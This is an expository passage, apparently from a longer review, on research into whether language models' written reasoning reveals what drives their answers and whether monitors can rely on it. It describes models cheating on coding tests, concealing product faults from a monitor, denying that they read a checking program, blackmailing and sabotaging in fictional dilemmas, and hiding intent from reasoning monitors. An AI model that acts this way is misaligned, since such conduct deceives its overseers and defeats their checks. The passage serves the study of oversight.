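The most common test of faithfulness resembles the experiments with a known audience. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She then asks it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, when C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably made the difference. She keeps only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and counts how often the chain of thought mentions the hint.

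Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before reasoning models were common. They added features to the prompts, such as an expert's suggested answer, and found that these swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), that study found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models had not omitted it for lack of space.

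Young repeated the test on 12 models released for anyone to run. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not clearly higher for larger models.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a later version of the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement could explain the difference. In another experiment Young cites, the same model mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A single rate therefore depends on the kind of hint and the scoring method as well as the model, so it is weak evidence about the model alone.

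Young scored each case in two ways. In one, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and a panel of three models judged only the cases where the program found none.

| Hint | Answers changed to match it | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
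|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, meaning a professor's opinion or an answer they supposedly gave earlier. Claude Sonnet 4's scores as the judge support this, but a word search ranks the professor's opinion as the hint they acknowledge most. The methods probably disagree because a model can mention the professor and then argue for the professor's answer on other grounds. The word search counts that as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. People do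 something similar when they say they knew what their partner thought but made up their own minds.

Chance also affects the lowest figure. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, which changed 186 of almost 6,000 answers. If about as many answers would have changed to the target answer without the hint, up to 186 of the 650 in the first row may have had nothing to do with it, and reasoning that didn't mention it would have been accurate. Excluding those 186 would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5 to about 50 per cent.

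Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers that a user sees. A rough word search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement in what they present to the user, which would make the chain of thought something like a private answer and the final text a public one. But the difference may instead arise because the instructions asked the models to select one option, and an answer that does only that will leave out most of the reasoning.

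### Hints about what the user thinks

A professor's opinion on a science question is some evidence about the truth, so a model that follows it may be deferring to an expert. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, came closer to the student's situation. They gave 15 models questions without agreed answers, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included signs of the user's outlook, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. For each model, they analysed only the questions on which it had not taken a firm position when those signs were absent.

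Under a stricter standard than a mention, the chain of thought had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models did this more often when the text stated the user's preference than when they had to infer it from something like an email or browsing history. They also did it less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model, when they found the information in a retrieved file than when the user's own message contained the same text. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

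The answers followed the user's outlook in roughly half of the cases analysed. Each issue had only two sides, so some answers could have matched by coincidence. In those cases, there would have been no decision to follow the user for the reasoning to record. But coincidence doesn't easily explain why the same words affected the reasoning less when they were in a file.

Kunka's students also rarely reported being influenced, but Kunka could only estimate how far each one had shifted. Gema and colleagues could compare each model's answer with the answer it gave to the same question when it had no information about the user.

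### Cutting short or altering the reasoning

A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning left something out, but not whether the reasoning it did write affected the answer. To test that, researchers change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning off partway through, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and then had the models answer. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

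If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, the answer didn't depend on that half. The model may have reached the answer early and written the rest to justify it, much as people do in defensive bolstering. Tests that insert a mistake into the reasoning are harder to interpret. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models can reach the correct answer even when their reasoning contains an error. The model might not have used the written reasoning, or it might have used it, detected the error and corrected it without writing that it had.

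If changing the text changes the answer, the text matters, but the words may still not mean what they appear to mean. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may write a justification for an answer it has already reached. It may need the extra calculation that comes with writing, even though the words don't reflect that calculation. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Hint tests check for the first, and cutting or altering the text checks for the second. Rewording checks for the third, because a change of phrasing should do no harm if only the plain meaning matters. Davies and Bearman point out that no single test detects all three.

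A chain of thought can also pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for C and none for B, and the model then chooses C because of those arguments. Altering the arguments would change the answer, so the reasoning did produce it. The reasoning would still be unfaithful by a hint test, because it omits the professor's opinion, which made the arguments one-sided. The same may be true of the student who prepared for her conservative partner. Her conservative thoughts could have changed her mind even if her notes didn't mention that she had gone looking for them.

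Tetlock and colleagues could not tell whether students' thoughts had shaped their ratings or the reverse. A researcher testing a model could keep the three arguments, delete the sentence about the professor and ask for the answer again. If the model still chose C, the arguments would be enough to produce the answer. If it went back to B, the hint must also have affected the answer directly.

Removing the chain of thought shows whether a model needs it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, describes a large increase in what the model can do without written reasoning. Tests by UK AISI, cited in the report, suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the length of task the model can manage this way. If a model can solve a problem without written reasoning, a correct answer is weak evidence that it used the reasoning it wrote.

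### Comparing the text with activity inside the model

Researchers can also look for information inside the network that is missing from the text. One method is a probe, a simple program that learns to predict some fact from the network's activity. Young cites work that used probes to test whether a model's internal activity contains information about the correctness of its answer, even when the chain of thought does not. If it does, researchers could detect some omissions that they couldn't find from the text alone.

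A probe shares a weakness with Zaki's brain scans. Activity that correlates with a fact shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it to choose its answer. A model's activity may reflect that the user is conservative, just as it reflects the user's spelling, even if the model doesn't tailor its answer to the user's politics.

But researchers can alter a language model in ways that psychologists can't alter a student. Young describes a method that makes a model unlearn a particular step of its reasoning and then tests whether its answer changes. If researchers only delete the step from the written reasoning, the model can still work it out without writing it down. Unlearning is meant to remove the step from the model itself, so it gives better evidence of whether the answer depended on that step, provided the model loses nothing else.

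### Whether models can shape their reasoning

People who manage an impression have to control what they present. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported how well 13 reasoning models could control their written reasoning when asked. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a standard test problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. They measured how often the models followed the instruction in their reasoning.

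The best model complied 15.4 per cent of the time and the worst 0.1 per cent. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had understood it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

A model that can't keep one word out of its chain of thought while it solves a problem probably can't keep up a misleading account of its motives either, which would limit how much of the reasoning could be deliberate presentation. This inference is uncertain because following an odd formatting rule is a different task from hiding a motive, and OpenAI describes its tasks as a proxy for the real behavior.

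A model's limited control over its written reasoning does not show that the reasoning is complete. A hint can affect an answer through computation that the model never writes down, and leaving it out doesn't require such control. People also shift towards their audience's views without noticing, so they aren't hiding the shift when they fail to mention it. OpenAI adds that reasoning could become harder to monitor for other reasons, such as training that grades it.

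The finding was out of date within the year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has far more control over its written reasoning than its predecessors. OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, from 750 to 1,250 tokens, because long reasoning is harder to control. Astra complied with the instruction in 60.9 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so whatever produced the answer was not in the text.

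OpenAI does not yet know why control increased. It rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, whereas a much smaller model in the March study lost most of its control during that stage. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. They expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. Other developers have seen less change so far. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic reported a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no more control in Gemini 4 Argon than in an earlier Gemini model after adjusting for length.

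Davies and Bearman stress that a model that can shape its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. OpenAI therefore also tested how much a reader can learn from Astra's reasoning when nobody has asked Astra to hide anything. In these tests, which Guan and colleagues had developed for *Monitoring Monitorability*, a second model reads the chain of thought and answers questions about what the first model did. Guan and colleagues had found that models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that a reader could usually learn more from longer reasoning.

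Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and often left out evidence the reader needed. On most of the tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length. It therefore seems more likely that Astra needs to write less than that its reasoning is for show. UK AISI has seen a similar trend across the advanced models it tests before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

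The length of a chain of thought only partly explained whether it mentioned what had influenced the answer. In a controlled test on health questions labelled "Patient opinion", OpenAI added information to what Astra read, and Astra's answers shifted. Even its longer chains of thought tended to justify those answers on seemingly independent grounds, much as the student might defend her new rating without mentioning her partner. Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions cited the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. For these questions, someone who read only the reasoning could miss an influence that Astra disclosed to the user.

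## What happens to written reasoning when it is graded in training

A model's chain of thought may leave out what influenced an answer because training rewarded chains of thought that left it out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or another language model that reads the attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A chain of thought is graded if the score depends on it, whether or not the developer intended that.

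*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) used a common version of this procedure, in which the model answers the same question eight times. If two answers score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The update makes every token of the successes more likely and every token of the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences.

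The chain of thought and the answer form one sequence of tokens, and the training update applies to all of it. Training shapes the reasoning even when the grader sees only the answer, because reasoning becomes more likely if good answers follow it. When the grader also sees the reasoning, how it reads can also raise or lower the score. OpenAI uses chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) that the company aims not to put strong pressure of this kind on them.

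### Discarding the attempts that admit a shortcut

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task, and in 40 of them it takes a forbidden shortcut, such as writing code that works only on the tests. In 30 of those 40, it writes in its chain of thought that it is taking the shortcut. The developer discards these 30 and trains the model to imitate the other 70, which include ten where it takes the shortcut without disclosing it.

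If the model learns to reproduce this mixture, its conduct improves, with shortcuts falling from 40 per cent of attempts to 14 per cent, but its chain of thought becomes less informative. A supervisor who read the reasoning could previously catch 30 of every 40 shortcuts, and now she catches none. A simple monitorability score, which multiplies the share of bad attempts she catches by the share of good attempts she correctly leaves alone, falls from 0.75 to zero.

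The developer has selected among attempts without making any single attempt more secretive. Tetlock could have produced a similar change by sending home every student whose notes contained a conservative argument. The remaining notes and ratings would have been more liberal, although nobody had changed her mind. Unlike sending students home, training builds the selected mixture into one network, which produces all later attempts.

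The better conduct may not last either, if shortcuts are also more likely to pass the tests. Suppose every shortcut passes but only 20 of the 60 honest attempts do, and the developer keeps only attempts that pass and admit nothing. The developer then keeps ten shortcuts and 20 honest attempts, so a third of the kept attempts are shortcuts. If the next 100 attempts have the same proportions and the developer selects again, shortcuts make up 60 per cent of those kept, and none of them admits it.

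In 2025, OpenAI ran experiments that trained a model's reasoning to meet a standard, such as not thinking about cheating. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that this training may improve performance in the short run but does not stop all misbehaviour and can make the model hide its intent.

### Penalties on the answer that affect the reasoning

Hiding the chain of thought from the grader may not be enough to stop training from changing it. Drori, Marks and colleagues tested this in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning. They rewarded models for completing a task and penalised them for writing certain things in the answer. The penalty was based only on the answer, but it also changed the chain of thought, an effect they call feedback spillover.

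Two mechanisms have been proposed for how penalizing a model for mentioning a hint in its answer could also make it less likely to mention the hint in its reasoning. The first is that one network writes both, so an adjustment that makes a phrase less likely in one can make it less likely in the other. The second is that the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so a model that has just written about the hint is more likely to mention it in its answer and lose points. Answers that avoid the penalty therefore tend to follow reasoning that doesn't mention the hint, and the training update makes that reasoning more likely too.

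In an earlier research note from the project, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the correct answer, so submitting the true size always failed. To pass, the model had to read the expected answer in the program or change the program.

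The program stored that answer under the name "ground truth". When the researchers penalised this phrase in the output, it almost disappeared from the chain of thought as well, and the model passed as often as before. The model typically wrote "answer" instead, so a reader could still see what it was doing.

In another version, a second model penalised any output that talked about reading the program. Early in training, the model's chain of thought openly mentioned the program and the answer stored in it. Later, the model went back to working through the grid and didn't mention the program. In most attempts, its output claimed that it couldn't read the program, in the same message that contained the command to read it. It made no such claims without the penalty. The penalty lowered the pass rate from 93.8 to 82.6 per cent, although a run four times as long reached 87 per cent.

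The researchers had an advantage over psychologists because they had made it impossible for the model to succeed honestly, so they knew how it got its answers regardless of what it wrote. The later paper used the same principle in two of its three tasks.

| Task and model | What the researchers penalised in the answer | Effect on the chain of thought | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a checking program (Qwen3-8B) | Mentions of the program | Fewer mentions, though the model still read the answer there | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
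| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (Qwen-14B) | The derivative written out in full | The full derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
| Questions with a hint that gives the answer (Qwen3-4B) | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | About as many mentions as with no penalty, but almost no reward |

Each remedy addresses one mechanism. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so a penalty on the answer doesn't change the model that reasons. "Reward targeting" updates the reasoning based only on success at the task, not on the penalty. In the third task, each remedy on its own kept the hint visible, but the model received less reward.

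In the other two tasks, the penalty changed only what the models wrote about their work. In the polynomial task, the researchers think a similar penalty changed how the model reasoned, rather than leading it to conceal its reasoning. The prompt included examples of a method that doesn't require the full derivative, but the model had not used that method before training. Once the researchers penalised the full derivative in the answer, the model stopped writing it anywhere and still solved the problems.

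These models are small, and readers of the research note pointed out that small models may barely distinguish their reasoning from their answers. If so, larger models might show less spillover. The models also left out things they didn't need to write down. Learning to do that is much easier than learning to hide steps they do need, which would require writing them in some kind of code.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

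Written reasoning can also become uninformative when a model isn't penalised for anything it mentions there. Yan and Hewitt trained three models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the model was told to stay within a word limit but was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it compared two responses that people had liked equally and was rewarded for choosing the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it wrote code and was rewarded only if the code passed some tests and failed others.

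By the end of training, the models did what the faulty reward favoured in 87 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 5 per cent for models trained with a correct reward. Another model, which read the reasoning to see whether it pursued the stated task, caught only 18 per cent of these violations. Some answers were three times the permitted length, although the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within the limit.

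The training gave the models no reason to conceal anything, so "hypocrisy" is a poor description of this. They kept reasoning about the instructions they had read, while the updates changed the answers that followed. Yan and Hewitt gave some of this reasoning to the original model, which had not been through this training. On the length task, it exceeded the limit about as often as it did after reading reasoning that openly stated the aim of exceeding it. The reasoning contained long lists of topics to cover, which led the model to write too much. A reader checking the reasoning for a plan to break the rules would have missed this effect on the answer.

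A different failure occurred in some runs of the coding task, where the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code", so the reader had almost nothing to judge.

Preliminary work at the UK AI Security Institute by Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. One had an extra penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, a common safeguard in training. Only the model without this penalty wrote reasoning that matched its cheating. The penalty may have kept the other model's reasoning close to the innocent text it used to write, but a difference between two runs could have other causes.

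### Rewards for informative reasoning

Training may also be able to make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that made their answers easier to predict. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an answer. The researchers divide an answer's probability after its own chain of thought by its average probability after all of them, and the reward is the logarithm of that ratio. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer is equally likely after every chain of thought, the reward is zero. A second term penalises the model for changing which answers it gives after a given chain of thought, which makes it harder to earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

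They tried this on a model that earlier training had taught to cheat on coding tasks without revealing it. The model cheated in 86.3 per cent of attempts, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated in 26.6 per cent of attempts, and the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the cheating. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85 attempts in 100 to about 17.

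Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing, from replacement, in which both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Most of the improvement in coding came from replacement, because the model mostly wrote correct programs where it used to cheat. Some came from revelation, since the remaining cheating was easier to detect.

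In another experiment, a customer-service model had learned from invented documents to conceal product faults. The documents also described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and might have the model shut down. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the reasoning. Yet the model denied known faults 55.6 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent originally, and the monitor caught only 39.5 per cent of the denials. The new training reduced the denial rate to 24.5 per cent, and the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of the remaining denials.

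This experiment comes closer to accountability than the others because the model had information about an audience, including what that audience wanted and could do. Kelman's powerful speaker had similar control over listeners. But the published figures compare the original model with one that had read all the documents, so they can't separate the effect of learning about the monitor from the effect of learning to conceal faults.

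Reasoning can also predict an answer without revealing what caused it. Anwar and colleagues gave a different model moral questions with a cue that favoured answer B. After the training, 32 per cent of its chains of thought contained a passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, up from 24 per cent, although chance could explain the increase. The model still chose B about as often as before. The training may have made the reasoning affect the answer more without reducing the cue's influence.

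In a more direct approach, Yan and Hewitt had another model compare high-scoring and low-scoring attempts and describe what the reward favoured. They then trained the original model again, adding this description to half of its prompts while it wrote its attempts and removing it before each update. The monitor now caught 85 per cent of the violations, but it also raised more false alarms about models trained with a correct reward, especially on the task of comparing responses. One model exceeded the word limit in 45 per cent of attempts instead of all of them.

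### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that an error had let the software that calculates rewards see the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning significantly, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

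Anthropic checked for one possible effect, a code hidden in the exact wording of the model's reasoning. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not relying on such a code. Anthropic doesn't assume the reasoning is complete. It claims only that if the model never writes about a topic, it probably can't do long, step-by-step reasoning about that topic.

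Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticised Anthropic over this error, which affected 8 per cent of episodes. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* counts the error as at least the second independent incident. A separate error had shown graders the reasoning in under 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of its training. Graders had also been able to see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid that. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, since a random sample of that size would miss the larger error only about once in 4,000 tries, though it would almost certainly miss the smaller one. Redwood also suggests changing only an attempt's reasoning to see whether the score changes.

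The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI then disclosed in May 2026 that some of its graders had also seen chains of thought. It had discovered this by building a system to detect such errors and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses two of the affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

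OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning and checked whether properties such as expressed confidence changed. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than the training of any released model, and the amounts of training tested were not enough to change these properties.

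Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the discovery had caused. Its remaining doubt is about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised only those mentions. Given the scale of the training, these cases, about 15 in every million attempts overall, might be enough to teach the model not to mention such a wish, without changing its other reasoning or its monitorability score. Redwood put the chance that grading had suppressed something of this kind at about 3 per cent. OpenAI staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

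The tests are too coarse to rule out a small effect on scores from graders seeing the reasoning. If two graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3 per cent of the time, OpenAI could not detect that seeing the reasoning had changed 1 per cent of the scores. The monitorability score has a similar limit. Guan and colleagues explain that OpenAI doesn't report it for a test in which too few problems bring out the behaviour, because the result would then depend mostly on chance.

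Redwood also doubts that accidental grading is the main problem at either company. It guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because training on outputs has also affected the chain of thought. A new model can also learn to write uninformative reasoning from text that older models wrote. On this view, a company could fix every error of the kind it disclosed and still have models with less informative reasoning.

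### Good behaviour on one test

Training can also improve a model's behaviour on a test without improving it much elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them.

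The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 cases like the test in which it behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1 per cent. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Anthropic warns that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

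Training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked better. A set of these about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like cases improved the test result as much, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each response to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19 per cent.

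The experiment shows that a model can learn to give good answers and reasons for them on one kind of case, and still behave no better on others. It doesn't show what happens when a developer grades private reasoning, because none of these examples included a chain of thought. The reasons were part of the answer a user would see.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Comparing these models with accountable people is only an analogy, because nobody designed the experiments on models to test it. Most of the tests that psychologists used have a rough counterpart in those experiments, but none has an exact one.

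| Test on people | Nearest counterpart for a model | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the discussion | Remove the penalty and test the model again | The network keeps the changes that the penalty made |
| Ask in private | Compare reasoning with and without notice of a monitor | The model may treat both as tests |
| Ask again after a delay | Test again after further training | Nothing fades in a model that nobody is training |
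| Ask about a related issue | Audit the model in unfamiliar situations | A model's behaviour in two situations may be less connected than a person's opinions |
| Attach a lie detector or scan the brain | Look for unwritten information in the network's activity | Researchers can also change the activity and see what happens |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a finding from the safety report on GPT-6 Astra that, in one evaluation, merely mentioning a monitor could make the model shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. This resembles the gap between people's public and private answers, and the motive is just as unclear. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company's evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which the models were instructed to do so.

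A private condition is hard to create for a model, because the model may treat almost any situation as a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's tools for examining the network indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing. Braghieri similarly had to persuade students that nobody would link their answers to them, but he could assume they knew what it was like to be unobserved.

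Training models on good values before reinforcement learning has given one encouraging result. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's values and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The improvement from this training survived later reinforcement learning, which could have undone it.

Graded models are least like accountable people in how rewards change them. A student who shifts towards her conservative partner knows that he exists and what he thinks. A reward changes a model even if the model has no information about the grader, as the example with 100 attempts shows. Some models do write about how a grader will score them, which OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, but training doesn't depend on it. Echterhoff's participants who exaggerated for money presumably discounted their own words because they knew why they had written them. A model may have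 no record of why it learned to write as it does, so it may have no basis for discounting its words.

An elastic shift also requires an earlier opinion to return to. If the student's meeting is cancelled, she can go back to what she thought that morning. A trained model may have no earlier private view to go back to, because training overwrites the network that produced its earlier answers. Anwar and colleagues restored informative reasoning with a new reward, and did not test whether it would have returned without one.

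Developers, however, can keep a copy of the model from before the training and make a comparison that psychologists can't. Anwar and colleagues gave the old coding model the new model's reasoning, and it wrote correct programs from it. When the new model was given the old model's reasoning, it did little better than the old model had. The training had therefore mainly changed the reasoning the model produced, and hardly changed the programs it wrote from a given piece of reasoning.
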